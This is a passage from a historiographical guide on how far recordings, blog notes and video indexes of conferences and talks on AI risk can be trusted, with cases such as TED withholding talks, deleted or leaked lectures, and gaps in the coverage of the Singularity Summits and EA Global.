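The blog notes help identify recordings even before anyone compares the wording. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave both the first and last talks of the conference. Someone who found a single video of "Anna Salamon, Singularity Summit 2009" could use the notes to work out which talk it was, and would know to look for the other.

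The bloggers were also independent of the organisers. Soon after the event they argued with The Speculist, a futurist blog, which they accused of misrepresenting them. They had no reason to protect the organisers by leaving out an awkward moment, though they may have been less generous in summarising arguments they disliked.

How much a historian can conclude from such notes depends on how complete they are, which the historian can estimate by comparing them with the video. Suppose the video contains 30 distinct points and the notes include 12 of them, or 40 per cent. If an editor removed one further point, and the blogger was equally likely to have recorded it, there is a 60 per cent chance that the notes don't contain it either. With three removed points, the chance that the notes miss all of them is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. With five, it is about 8 per cent. So if the notes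 contain nothing that is missing from the video, an editor probably didn't cut many points, but could easily have cut one or two.

In practice, bloggers aren't equally likely to record every point. They seldom write down thanks and verbal slips, which editors cut most often, but they tend to write down provocative remarks. The notes should therefore reveal more of the cuts that matter to a historian than the calculation suggests. Tiredness has the opposite effect, because tired bloggers record less. The New Atlantis described the two days as "something of a blur", and the order of its posts places Yudkowsky in the last batch of talks.

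People summarise loosely, so a point that appears only in the notes doesn't prove that the recording was cut. Cool Hunting reported that Yudkowsky had told the TED audience that AIs could create biological and chemical weapons, manipulate governments and influence people with false information. In the text of the released video, he mentions an engineered virus and very persuasive AI, both in his answers to the host, but not chemical weapons or governments. The reporter probably filled out a remembered answer with familiar fears about AI, though TED could have cut a passage.

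### Slides the camera missed

Yudkowsky had no slides at TED, so his words are nearly the whole of that talk. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, relied heavily on slides when he spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning at that year's Singularity Summit, but the camera mostly stayed on him. One viewer complained that at 13 minutes 52 seconds the video showed only Hassabis while he explained a graph, so the viewer had to remember his words and go back to an earlier shot to see what he was describing.

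The recording is hard to use even if nobody cut a word. A historian can cite it for the general approach Hassabis favoured, but it is weaker evidence for anything that depended on the graph, such as how fast he thought a technology was improving. The slide may be visible at another moment, but the viewer still can't see which part he was pointing to. A transcript is worse, because it includes phrases such as "this line here" without showing the line.

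Another viewer looked for the slides online and found a page of Hassabis's publications but no presentation. The organiser, the Singularity Institute, had not updated its collection of presentations since 2007. When a forum user asked why, its media director replied that getting speakers to send their files was extremely difficult, because many were very busy and didn't care, and repeated reminders annoyed them. He added that it "looks awkward" to post an incomplete set. The institute may therefore have held back slides that speakers did send, so a missing file doesn't mean that the speaker refused to share it.

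Speakers' own websites, such as Omohundro's, are a better place to look. For Hassabis, the papers on his publications page are probably the most promising sources, because researchers often reuse published figures in talks. A matching figure may still differ from the one he showed, as he could have added a line or changed a label for the Summit audience.

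## Talks that were withheld or taken down

Historians can compare versions of a talk only if at least one has been released. Organisers leave many recordings unpublished and seldom explain why, and speakers sometimes ask for a video to be taken down after people have begun watching it. In four well-known cases between 2012 and 2025, emails, public statements or leaks reveal something about who kept a talk from the public and why. Two involve TED, which has also described its general process for choosing talks.

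### How TED chooses talks

TED chooses which speakers to invite separately from which recordings to put on its website. According to Business Insider's *The head of TED reveals the 3-pronged test*, a talk reaches the stage only if it offers a fresh perspective, proposes solutions and inspires people. In *What makes a great TED Talk*, Cohen told TEDx organisers that when choosing talks for the website, her team asked whether a talk was "new, fresh and relevant" and whether people were sharing it. She said people share videos that move them, teach them something or feel urgent.

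These tests could affect the record of AI risk in opposite directions. Cohen said that Al Gore had given a definitive talk on climate change, so later speakers on the subject needed a new angle, such as an iceberg photographer's. If TED treated AI the same way, it would prefer the first warning about runaway machines to the tenth, and a count of its videos would understate how often speakers repeated the argument. But a frightening prediction feels urgent, so TED might choose it over a sober talk about technical progress. Nobody can tell from the criteria alone which effect was larger.

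A talk can also please its live audience and still seem unsuitable for the website. Cohen's example was an attendee's account of a trip to North Korea. It fascinated the audience in California but had "the wrong tone" for the wider world. She saw nothing wrong with it in its original setting.

Competition for places probably explains most omissions. Anderson described the numbers in a public reply of May 2012, reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Myth of the Rich as Job Creators* (2012). TED posted one talk a day on its home page, and it could choose from more than 250 a year from its own conferences and up to 10,000 from TEDx events. Featuring a single year's talks would have taken about 28 years. But 250 conference talks would fit into a year with more than 100 days to spare, so if TED left one out, it had preferred to feature something else.

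TEDx talks go on YouTube, where there is no daily limit, but organisers may withhold a talk that breaks TED's content guidelines. If a speaker can't document a claim, TED may publish the video with an editors' note or remove it from search results. In extreme cases it may take the video down or refuse to publish it. A video removed from search results presumably still plays for anyone with the link, but a historian who builds a sample by keyword search won't find it. Many of TED's warnings concern health advice, but a strict organiser might also object to a speaker who predicts an AI catastrophe, because the speaker can't cite a study of an event that hasn't happened.

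### Nick Hanauer on inequality

Nick Hanauer, a venture capitalist and early investor in Amazon, spoke on 1 March 2012 at TED University, part of that year's TED conference. He argued that middle-class customers, not rich businesspeople, create jobs, so taxing the rich to pay for investments would benefit both groups.

TED's view of the talk changed over the next two months. According to Truthdig's *TED Decides Not to Post Income Inequality Talk*, Anderson told colleagues by email in early April that it was probably among the most politically controversial talks TED had ever run. He was then concerned about when to post it. International Business Times' *TED Censors Seattle Multimillionaire Nick Hanauer’s Talk On Income Inequality* (2012) explains that TED was about to release another sensitive talk, by Melinda Gates on contraception. In late April someone at TED wrote to Hanauer, "I want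 to put this talk out into the world!" On 7 May Anderson told him that TED would not release it.

In his email, Anderson gave politics as the reason. "Even if the talk was rated a home run, we couldn't release it," he wrote, because it took one party's side in an election year. He added that he shared Hanauer's disgust at rising inequality. The magazine *National Journal* broke the story in mid-May, and Anderson replied publicly with a longer list of reasons. He called the talk explicitly partisan and some of its arguments unconvincing, and said the audience had given it mediocre ratings and TED had better talks to post. He also released the video.

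The two explanations are compatible, since TED told *National Journal* that it avoided both partisan talks and poorly rated ones. But the email shows that TED would not have posted this talk even if it had been rated well. Neither document can be taken as entirely candid, because Anderson says that Hanauer's public relations firm had already threatened to go to the press when he wrote the email, so he may have chosen his words with reporters in mind. His April message to colleagues is better evidence of what worried him. The extracts that reporters quoted from it concern controversy and timing, but he may have criticised the talk's quality elsewhere in the message.

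Hanauer thought TED was hiding its real motive. In a statement quoted in Gawker's *The 'Tax the Rich' Talk TED Deemed 'Too Political' to Post*, he asked why TED had let him speak if the subject was too political, when it had known for months what he would say. Crooks and Liars (2012), a political blog that took his side, found only one reference to parties in the talk, a remark that Democrats seldom challenged a belief Republicans held about job creation. It also noted that most of the crowd seemed to give Hanauer a standing ovation. The ovation doesn't disprove Anderson's claim about ratings, which TED never published, because people may stand out of politeness and then give a low score.

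A historian of ideas would have lost little if TED had kept the video private. Gawker linked to the text of the talk, and Hanauer had published many of the same arguments, some in identical language, in a Bloomberg article the previous December. But without the video, nobody outside TED could have checked the claim about partisanship against what he said on stage, or seen the audience stand.

### Coleman Hughes on colour blindness

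Coleman Hughes, a writer and podcaster, spoke at TED2023 on 19 April, probably the day after Yudkowsky. He defended colour blindness, the idea that people should treat others without regard to race in private life and in public policy. In September 2023 he described what happened next in an essay for The Free Press, *Why Is TED Scared of Color Blindness?* Shasha (2023) copied the whole essay to an online discussion group under the hostile title *More Rebbitzin Bengelsdorf White Supremacy*.

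According to Hughes, TED's curators had worked on the talk with him and its fact-checkers had approved it. The next day Anderson told him that Black@TED, a group of Black employees, was upset. Two weeks later Anderson wrote that some staff were arguing against posting the talk. He also passed on a social scientist's criticism that a large body of research contradicted the talk. The social scientist turned out to be Adam Grant of the University of Pennsylvania.

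TED then proposed adding a moderated conversation to the end of the video. Hughes refused because he thought this would imply that his argument needed a caveat. Anderson suggested releasing the talk and a debate as separate videos at the same time, and Hughes objected again. They agreed that TED would release and promote the talk normally and publish a debate at least two weeks later.

TED's side accepts much of this story but gives different reasons. HotAir's *TED responds* (2023) reproduces a statement in which Grant said that TED had asked him for a confidential assessment in early May, and that he was concerned about the evidence, not the argument. Anderson wrote that many in the audience had received the talk with "huge enthusiasm", while others heard it as a dangerous attack on progress in race relations. Why Evolution Is True's *Jesse Singal on Coleman Hughes vs. TED* (2023), a blog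 post critical of TED, quotes Anderson as saying that "it's right to take pause" when staff feel that someone is attacking their identity.

TED kept to the agreement about timing on its website but not on YouTube. It posted the talk on its site on 28 July and the debate on 11 August, two weeks later. The YouTube page for Hughes (2023) gives 9 August as the upload date, two days before the debate, and Hughes wrote that TED uploaded the talk there only after he emailed to ask.

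The release dates can also mislead viewers about the order of events. Shore Fire Media's *Does Color Blindness Perpetuate Racism?* announced that the debate would be taped on 24 July, four days before the talk came out. Someone who watches the two videos in order of release might think Hughes was using the debate to answer online critics of the talk, but those critics hadn't seen the talk when the debate was taped.

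Hughes's remaining complaint was about promotion. On 17 August his talk had 73,000 views on TED's site, while the five talks released around it had between 460,000 and 787,000. Anderson replied that TED had put the other talks on its daily podcast, which brings a much larger audience, and that the podcast had its own curation team. A commenter at The Free Press quoted this reply and asked whether the podcast team was responsible. The question is fair, because Anderson attributed the decision to another part of TED without giving the reason for it. The podcast did carry the talk, *A case for color blindness* (Hughes, 2023), on 16 November, seven weeks after the essay. The timing is consistent with either an ordinary queue or a response to bad publicity.

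The videos show almost no sign of the dispute. When Anderson introduced Open to Debate's *Does Color Blindness Perpetuate Racism?* (2023), he said that ideas need testing and that the talk had drawn "a lot of pushback", but he didn't mention that his own staff had asked him not to publish it. The delay before posting wouldn't have revealed the dispute either. Hughes's talk took about fourteen weeks to appear and Yudkowsky's took twelve, and nobody has documented a similar argument over Yudkowsky's. View counts can also mislead historians, because a low figure may reflect how TED promoted a talk rather than how much viewers cared about the subject.

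### Eric Schmidt on Google and AI

Stanford University's School of Engineering posted a talk by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on YouTube on 13 August 2024. Futurism (2024) reproduced a social media post from that day with a clip attached. The post shows when the talk was uploaded, but not when it was given. Schmidt discussed the future of AI and said Google had fallen behind because it had decided that work-life balance and working from home were "more important than winning".

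The video stayed online for about a day. On 14 August Schmidt told *The Wall Street Journal* that he "misspoke about Google and their work hours", and Shibu reported that the video came down at Schmidt's request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP*, described the video as deleted. But according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google CEO blames “work life balance” for Google’s AI missteps* (2024), it was made private, which would mean that it was still on YouTube but only invited accounts could watch it. The difference would matter to a historian who wanted to ask Stanford for access.

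Taking the video down did little to suppress the controversial remark. One clip of it reached 1.4 million views, and Fortune (2025) was still quoting it in an article on working hours thirteen months later. The less quotable parts were more likely to be lost, since few people clip a careful explanation of where AI is going. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported Schmidt's advice to students to steal TikTok's intellectual property and "clean up the mess" later, but that passage was scandalous too. The easiest parts of the talk to find are therefore the ones that embarrassed him, and they may not be representative of the rest.

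Schmidt apologized only for his remarks about Google's working hours, so the removal isn't evidence that he had changed his mind about AI or that Stanford objected to his views on it.

### Peter Thiel's private lectures

Peter Thiel, who had helped found the Singularity Summits, gave four private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, noted that the organiser, the ACTS 17 Collective, would not record or publish them. According to The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025), the event listing told the audience to keep the contents off the record. Somebody recorded the lectures anyway, and the *Post* reported on the recordings on 10 October, four days after the last lecture.

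The lectures belong in a history of AI safety because Thiel attacked people who warn about AI. He argued that a modern Antichrist would be a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", and Fortune (2026) reports that he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg as an example and paired her with Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* noted that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky's work. If the recordings had not leaked, a historian relying on published videos could have seen Thiel at the Summits beside Yudkowsky but missed one of the clearest signs of how much they had come to disagree.

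Leaked recordings are harder to check than published ones. The Nerd Reich obtained transcripts for *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* and compared them with the audio, which it agreed not to publish. According to the article, Reuters, *The Guardian* and the *Post* also had transcripts. The match between the outlets' accounts is good evidence that Thiel gave these lectures and used these words. It is weaker evidence of what he emphasized, because the outlets may all have worked from the same leak and they chose a few striking sentences from about eight hours of speech. Readers can't tell from those sentences whether AI was a main theme or a passing example.

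Thiel may not have wanted secrecy. In *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, Clarke (2025) quotes him telling his audience that keeping something quiet was "a pretty good marketing shtick". Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the series in Rome in March 2026 and co-wrote two essays on the subject for the religious journal *First Things*. Comparing the essays with the leaked transcripts would show which remarks he was willing to publish under his own name. The private wording isn't necessarily truer, because a speaker may be franker in private but may also exaggerate to entertain the audience.

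### Editorial choice or suppression?

TED's defenders saw the Hanauer case as ordinary editing. Anderson compared the decision to a newspaper turning down an opinion article, and TNW's *Banned TED talk wasn’t banned after all* (2012) agreed that TED just hadn't chosen the talk. TED had far more recordings than places on its home page, and Hanauer remained free to publish his argument elsewhere. Common Dreams (2012) was not fully convinced by Anderson, but it also distinguished a website declining a speech from a government violating someone's right to free speech.

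A reader commenting on Open Culture's *The Idea TED Didn’t Consider Worth Spreading* pointed out a weakness in the newspaper comparison. Printing an article takes up space, but TED had already filmed Hanauer and could have uploaded the video for almost nothing. Anderson seems to have seen the point, because his reply mentioned that TED might post complete archives of future conferences away from the home page. TED could then have kept its home page for the talks it admired and left the others available to anyone who looked for them.

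In Hughes's case the critics had a stronger argument, because TED had approved his script before he spoke and asked for special conditions afterwards. Singal argued in *Organizational Leaders Like Chris Anderson Should Stop Indulging Their Most Hysterical Employees* that Anderson gave in to angry staff. A writer for Braver Angels, a group that promotes political dialogue, defended the compromise. Both are friends of Hughes. Braver Angels had faced similar objections to a debate on voter fraud in 2021. It held the debate, but first released a podcast in which its staff argued over whether to do so. The writer thought an organisation could reasonably respect its staff's concerns in this way, though he declined to judge the complaint about promotion.

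"Suppression" fits best when an organiser applies a rule to one side only. Crooks and Liars accused TED of this over Hanauer's talk, noting that TED had posted talks by the climate scientist James Hansen and by Melinda Gates on subjects that were also political. The comparison gives the charge some support, but proving it would require a list of the political talks TED turned down, including those that favoured lower taxes, and TED has not published one. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that politics influenced the decision on Hanauer and staff objections influenced the handling of Hughes, whether or not TED was entitled to act as it did.

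A sincere policy of avoiding partisan talks in election years would remove them from the record just as hostility would. But the motive matters when a historian tries to guess what else is missing, because a rule against partisanship would remove talks from both sides, whereas pressure from staff would mostly remove talks they disliked.

No one in these cases refused or removed a talk because the speaker argued for or against AI risk. TED withheld Hanauer's talk over economics and party politics, and the argument about Hughes concerned race. Schmidt regretted a comment about office hours, and Thiel set his own terms of secrecy. The early copy of Yudkowsky's talk became private, but TED later released its own video. These cases show that organisers and speakers can keep a talk from viewers because of its content, but they neither show nor rule out that anyone did so to one side of the AI debate.

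### Why famous removals are a poor sample

Historians know about these cases because they became news, and the coverage helped preserve the talks. TED released Hanauer's video after the accusation of censorship, and MPR News was still discussing his argument on public radio on 1 June, in *Are middle class consumers the real job creators?* (2012). His talk is now much easier to find than one that TED passed over in the same year without press coverage.

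Someone who generalises from news reports can greatly overestimate the share of talks withheld for their arguments and still miss most of those talks. Suppose organisers leave 200 talks unposted, 190 because they were dull or there was no room, and 10 because of what the speakers argued. If four of those ten speakers go to the press, and only one of the other 190 does, the public hears of five cases. Four of the five, or 80 per cent, concern a disputed argument, although such disputes account for only 5 per cent of the omissions. The other six talks left out for their arguments remain unknown.

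The speakers in the famous cases were also unusually able to attract publicity. Hanauer could pay a public relations firm, Hughes wrote for a publication that would print his story, and Schmidt and Thiel are billionaires whose remarks make headlines. Most early researchers on AI risk had none of these advantages. They also had a reason to keep quiet, since a speaker who accuses an organiser of censorship may not be invited back.

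Organisers also have reasons not to explain why they withheld a talk. Holmes's *Is income inequality too controversial for TED?* quotes an email in which Anderson wrote that TED did not release many of its talks and did not comment publicly on why, because doing so would be unfair to the speakers. The policy spares speakers embarrassment, but it also protects organisers who withhold a talk because they dislike its argument, and an outsider can't tell whether that was the reason or the talk was dull.

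Pressure on organisers can also stop a talk before it is recorded. In 2024 five TED fellows resigned and asked Anderson to drop several speakers from that year's programme, as one of those speakers recounted in The Free Press' *Hello, and Welcome to My TED Talk*. The request became public because TED had already announced the names. If an organiser quietly dropped a speaker before the announcement, no deleted video or missing title in the programme would show that it had happened.

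## Programmes compared with the videos that were posted

Most conferences publish a programme, so a historian can find gaps by looking for a recording of each session listed. An event's coverage is the share of its sessions with a recording that people can watch. Scandals are a poor guide to what is missing, because this method also finds missing talks that nobody argued about.

Coverage can differ by subject. Suppose a conference had 40 sessions, 10 of them on AI risk, and the organisers posted 20 videos, 8 of them on AI risk. Coverage is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent, for the whole event, but 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, for AI risk. The subject took up a quarter of the programme and fills 40 per cent of the videos. In general:

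share of the videos = share of the programme × (coverage of the subject ÷ coverage of the whole event)

Here that is 25 × (80 ÷ 50) = 40 per cent. If the organisers had posted half of the AI risk sessions and half of everything else, the videos would still show the right share. A difference in coverage between subjects distorts a count of subjects, but low coverage alone doesn't. A historian has to calculate both figures to see the distortion.

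### The 2010 Singularity Summit

The 2010 Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. The best baseline would be the final version of the full speaker list on the Summit's own website, to which a Lifeboat Foundation notice referred readers. Earlier publicity is much less reliable. A press release of 2 June, *The Singularity Summit* (2010), named eleven speakers, three of whom appear in neither of the later indexes of Summit talks: Allan Snyder, who studied magnetic stimulation of the brain; Joe Tsien, who had bred smarter mice; and Anita Goel, a physicist who ran a nanotechnology company.

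A historian who used the press release as a programme would conclude that three talks had gone missing. Snyder and Tsien more likely dropped out. A preview by the blog network We Blog the World doesn't mention them, though it didn't name everyone. The preview lists Goel on the second day, so she may have cancelled late or spoken without any video being made public. The press release also left out Yudkowsky, Hassabis and Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, so it is an especially bad baseline for the AI talks.

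Combining the three lists of recordings gives 22 sessions that certainly took place. The first, *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), was a forum post that began with eight videos and grew to twelve. The other two are the forum index *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* and the later index on MIRI's website.

| List | Sessions listed for 2010 | Share of the 22 | Missing |
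|---|---|---|---|
| *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* | 12 | 55% | Ten talks, most of them on brains, medicine and animals |
| *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* | 20 | 91% | Talks by Eliezer Yudkowsky and José Cordeiro |
| MIRI | 21 | 95% | Debate between Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray |

These percentages are upper limits, because a baseline compiled from lists of recordings can't include a session that nobody recorded. If Goel did speak, there were at least 23 sessions, and the three figures fall to 52, 87 and 91 per cent.

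The forum index has "all" in its title but omits Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism", and Cordeiro's talk on energy, though both had been among the first twelve videos announced. It lists Yudkowsky in 2010 only as one of four people on a panel. Nobody has explained the omissions. Perhaps no reader asked about these two talks, as one did about the missing talks from 2011.

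We Blog the World's preview of the 2010 Summit has Yudkowsky speaking on the second day, but this index lists no talk of his own for that year. It has nothing by him for 2008 either, so someone counting from it would conclude that he spoke alone only once in the three Summits from 2008 to 2010, when the true figure is at least two. In the press release, Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute, said that the conference was shifting its focus to neuroscience, bioscience and cognitive enhancement. A historian who read that alongside the index might wrongly conclude that the institute had taken its best-known thinker on AI risk off the 2010 programme.

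The same omission barely affects a count of subjects. Judging by their titles, seven of the 22 sessions (32 per cent) were about building or measuring artificial intelligence: the talks by Hassabis, Legg, Ben Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil, John Tooby and David Hanson, and the panel. All seven are among the 20 items in the index, where they make up 35 per cent. Yudkowsky's title doesn't mention AI, and the preview described his talk as a philosophical defence of the common-sense view that "of course we should make life better". If a reader of the transcript counted the talk as being about AI, the share would be eight of 22, or 36 per cent, which is still only about a point from the index's figure.

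The first announcement gives a worse picture of the subjects, making the Summit seem more about AI than it was. Five of its twelve videos (42 per cent) were about AI, because the organisers had posted five of the seven AI sessions but only seven of the other fifteen.

Coverage of AI risk alone is hardly worth calculating for 2010. Hanson's "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." is the only title that refers to making AI safe, and the forum index includes it. If Yudkowsky's talk also counts, the index has one of two such sessions, and its coverage drops from 100 to 50 per cent. With so few talks, a historian should name the missing ones and leave out the percentage.

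### What the other years show

The two indexes also differ for 2006 and 2007. For 2006, MIRI's index has 15 items and the forum's has 13. The two extra items are panel discussions with audience questions. For 2007, MIRI's has 25 and the forum's has 24, because the forum's index lists Adams and Wallach in one entry. The lists for 2008, 2009 and 2011 match. In total, from 2006 to 2011, MIRI's index has 131 items and the forum's has 127.

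Three of the six sessions that appear in only one index are discussions: the two panels from 2006 and the debate between Sejnowski and Bray, who disagreed about how soon scientists would be able to imitate biological systems realistically. That question mattered to anyone trying to predict when AI would match the brain. Six is a small number, but discussions are plausibly easy to lose. Unlike a lecture, a discussion may have no clear author or proper name, so a compiler working through a list of speakers can miss it.

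A year's record may be incomplete even when the indexes match, as the 2009 Summit shows. A copy of its programme survives in *Conference sessions* (2009), which a blogger who planned to attend posted four days before the event. The programme lists 32 sessions, but both indexes list 31. The missing one is a talk on DNA nanotechnology by Ned Seeman of New York University.

Seeman did speak. A blogger for The New Atlantis, writing from the hall on 3 October, called his talk "a low-level sidetrack" and referred readers to a colleague's notes on a talk with the same title five years earlier. If every item in the indexes had a working video, coverage for 2009 is therefore 31 out of 32, or 97 per cent. The missing talk was about DNA, so on the same assumption coverage of AI risk is 100 per cent, however the subject is defined. The two indexes probably agree because one compiler copied the other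 or both worked from the same set of videos, so their agreement is no evidence that only one talk is missing.

Both indexes credit the 2009 "Conversation on the Singularity" to the mathematician Stephen Wolfram alone, but the programme also lists the science fiction writer Gregory Benford. Orban (2009) praised their conversation in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a review published the day after the event. Someone searching either index for Benford would find only his lecture on longevity. Orban also counted "over 30 speeches and panels", which fits the programme's 32.

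The share of talks with a posted video depends on when it is measured. Omohundro was still waiting for his video three weeks after the 2007 Summit, and The New Atlantis reported on 10 November, more than five weeks after the 2009 Summit, that a few of that year's videos were missing. A count made that day would have been lower than one made later from the indexes. The order of release can matter even if every video eventually appears, because journalists and bloggers write about a conference soon after it and can link only to videos that are already online.

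A listed video may also fail to play. When the first 2010 videos appeared on Vimeo, several viewers saw only a still picture of the speaker, and one found that some videos played in Firefox while others never started. A historian should open each link, preferably in more than one browser, and note the date. Later failures of the Summit's links would lower the figures further.

Unofficial copies can raise coverage figures. After one viewer failed to find Hassabis's 2010 slides, another wrote in the same discussion that the talk "now has slides" and linked to a page on a personal website. No official index would have led a historian to that page. Historians should therefore report two coverage figures, one that counts only the organiser's own recordings and one that includes other people's copies.

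### Conferences on effective altruism

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Global conferences and supports regional ones known as EAGx. In 2020, *Where to find EA-related videos* suggested that the centre's YouTube channel had all or most EA Global talks since 2016. Historians cannot safely assume the same for later years.

In 2023 the organisers recorded fewer talks than usual at some conferences to save money, but they still recorded more than 100 over the year. The talks they posted came from seven events, from the San Francisco Bay Area to India. Judging coverage requires the number of sessions in the programmes, because 100 recordings would be 80 per cent of 125 sessions but only 25 per cent of 400.

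A forum member suggested that volunteers could film the remaining talks on their phones, and guessed that this would be worth the effort if five people watched at least 20 minutes of each. One of the organisers replied that it would be a fair amount of work for a low-quality product that few people would watch. That reasoning is sensible for running a channel, but it doesn't account for future historians, who may be the only people with a use for a poor recording of a minor session.

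The organisers recorded audio of most talks at that year's Boston conference and hoped to publish many of them as text. Few seem to have appeared on EA Global, the forum account that the centre uses for talks and transcripts. The newest of its 383 posts is a transcript from a Boston conference, on relations between the United States and China. It is about two years old, and the next newest posts are about five years old. Speakers may have published other transcripts under their own names, and the audio may still exist, so a historian who needs a particular Boston talk could ask the centre for it.

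When someone asked about the videos from EAGx Virtual, an online conference, an organiser answered that the team needed to review the footage and confirm with speakers before posting. Either step could keep a talk off the channel, and viewers would have no way to tell whether the speaker had refused or the recording was faulty.

### A thousand videos out of sight

The centre later hid many older talks from its channel without deleting them. When a forum user noticed that a video was missing, Madeleine, the centre's new content and campaigns specialist, explained that this was intentional. The team was cleaning up the channel and had begun by unlisting older videos, which would still play through a direct link or on web pages that embedded them. She wrote that there were "quite literally around a thousand videos" and that going through them one by one would have taken too long. The team planned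 to relist the video the user had asked about and 20 to 30 others.

Madeleine's reasons were that the centre wanted fewer, better-produced videos on its main channel and planned a separate channel for talks from EA Global and EAGx. Unlisting was meant to keep the main channel tidy during the change. A copy of the forum that preserves her comments gives no dates, so they don't show when the talks were unlisted. A count of the centre's videos should include the conference channel as well as the main one, and a talk's absence from either doesn't prove that the centre deleted it.

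Unlisting a video hides it from search but leaves it viewable by link, so coverage can be measured in two ways, with very different results. If the team unlisted all thousand videos and relisted 30, someone searching the channel would find 3 per cent of them, while someone with a full set of links could watch every one. Historians who work by keyword search would see little sign that the other 97 per cent existed.

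Like the centre, Brobin (2026) favoured a tidier channel. In *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube*, he advised the charity Giving What We Can to consider unlisting videos that were "no longer relevant or of a low quality". He argued that mixing different kinds of material makes it hard for viewers to find what they want, and he suspected that YouTube's recommendation system penalises it. This is sensible advice for attracting viewers, but historians often most need the talks that are no longer relevant, such as those with predictions about AI that turned out wrong.

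Brobin also described YouTube search results from around January 2026. A search for "wild animal suffering" brought up mostly lectures from effective altruism conferences, so some conference talks were still easy to find. The top three results for "AI extinction risk" each had more than ten million views. Conference talks seldom get that many views, so a historian of AI risk who relies on search will mostly find popular videos, even if nobody has unlisted anything.

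People can also lose access to unlisted videos. In the summer of 2021, the digital preservation blog Data Horde reported that YouTube was making older unlisted videos private, which would stop direct links from working for most people, and asked for help copying the videos first. YouTube could do the same again, so anyone studying these talks has good reason to save copies of the unlisted ones now.

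### A list made in 2021

Old lists of links become useful when a channel hides its videos. Slattery (2021) announced the largest one for effective altruism on 26 July in *A spreadsheet with titles and links for over 1900 YouTube EA videos*. He spent about four hours on it, using a browser tool to copy links from the channels in *Where to find EA-related videos* and adding some results from YouTube searches.

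One reader soon noticed duplicates in the list, including a talk on fundraising from a 2018 conference in the Netherlands, and Slattery removed about 200 more rows. Another reader then found that some titles and links no longer matched. A video about the charity Deworm the World, for example, was attached to a title five rows away. Slattery worked out that removing duplicate titles had shifted one column against the other, so he went back to an earlier version and left the duplicates in.

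A historian can avoid both problems by ignoring the titles at first. Every YouTube address contains a code that identifies one video, so two rows with the same code are the same upload. Two rows with the same title but different codes may be an original and a re-upload, and both are worth keeping because one copy may outlast the other. After removing repeated codes, the historian can open each link and sort the videos into public, unlisted, private and deleted. The current title should come from YouTube, because the one in the spreadsheet may belong to another row.

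Such a recount would show how many of the listed videos had survived. If 1,900 different videos were on the list and 1,710 still played, survival would be 90 per cent. Survival could be that high even if coverage were only 30 per cent, because the list never included talks that nobody had posted by July 2021.

Slattery declined to add one channel about AI research papers because its videos were "a bit too technical and diverse". This was reasonable in a guide to effective altruism, but it makes the spreadsheet a poor baseline for the whole public discussion of AI. The spreadsheet is a much better baseline for conference talks, since copying a complete channel takes little judgement.

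For later years, Bergman's *EAG Talks*, an audio feed, gives a date, an event and a YouTube link for each talk. One entry is a talk by Esben Kran, from a 2023 conference in the Nordic countries, about doing AI safety research outside the field's main hubs. If the centre unlisted the original video, the feed's link would still lead to it. If YouTube made the video private, the audio might survive separately.

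### Meetings that nobody filmed

All of these counts begin with a public programme, which some meetings don't have. Organisers of closed meetings may keep even the guest list private. Others use the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so posting a public video would break the rule. A recording of Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist exists only because someone broke the organiser's terms.

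It is better to list closed meetings separately, with whatever is known about who attended and what they discussed, and to look for reports, memoirs and emails about them. Giving them a coverage of zero and averaging them with the other meetings would be misleading, because the organisers never meant to publish any sessions and, without a programme, nobody knows how many there were.

Open conferences also include private conversations. People at EA Global spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, and some skip talks to attend them. A researcher might present a cautious case for AI safety on stage and then privately tell a colleague that they were more worried than the talk suggested. Even if the conference posted every talk, the videos would preserve only what the researcher said on stage.

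Meetings can also be partly closed. *Where to find EA-related videos* includes recordings from a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. Before using them to describe the mood of the meeting, a historian should check whether the organisers filmed the discussions as well as the prepared talks.

### How the reason for a gap changes the bias

A historian who finds that videos of half a conference's talks are missing will want to know why, because the reason affects which talks are missing. When money is short, organisers are likely to film the main stage and not the small rooms. The surviving videos then over-represent well-known speakers and general talks compared with newcomers and technical sessions, which makes the field look more dominated by a few famous people than it was. Regional conferences may also have more of their talks go unrecorded than large ones.

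Speakers with something to lose, such as government officials, employees of AI companies and researchers with unpublished results, are more likely to refuse consent for a video to be posted than someone promoting a book. Refusals could reduce the first-hand evidence of how companies and governments were dealing with AI, even if the number of posted talks on the subject hardly changed.

Poor technical quality is probably the least harmful reason for not posting a video, since a microphone can fail whatever the speaker believes. But a panel needs several microphones and an audience discussion needs one that moves around the room, so bad sound will exclude more debate than lecturing.

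Hiding videos to protect a channel's image mainly removes older talks from view. The centre started with its older videos, so a historian who counted only the videos still visible might think that interest in a subject began suddenly after the cut-off. This would be a serious mistake for AI risk, which has a long early history of talks. These gaps are easier to fill than gaps with other causes, because the videos still exist and old lists contain the links.

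Confidentiality keeps entire meetings out of the public record, probably the ones where people with power spoke most freely. This can make the public debate look more polite or more divided than the private one, and historians can't tell which by counting public videos.

Organisers seldom publish their reasons for not posting a talk, but the programme may offer clues. A historian can note the room, time, speaker and employer for each missing session. If nearly every gap is in one room, the organisers probably had no camera there. If the gaps are spread across rooms but several speakers worked for the same company, the company may have refused permission. If every session from before a certain year is missing from the channel but links in old lists still work, someone probably hid the older videos while tidying the channel.

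## Recordings that disappeared or moved

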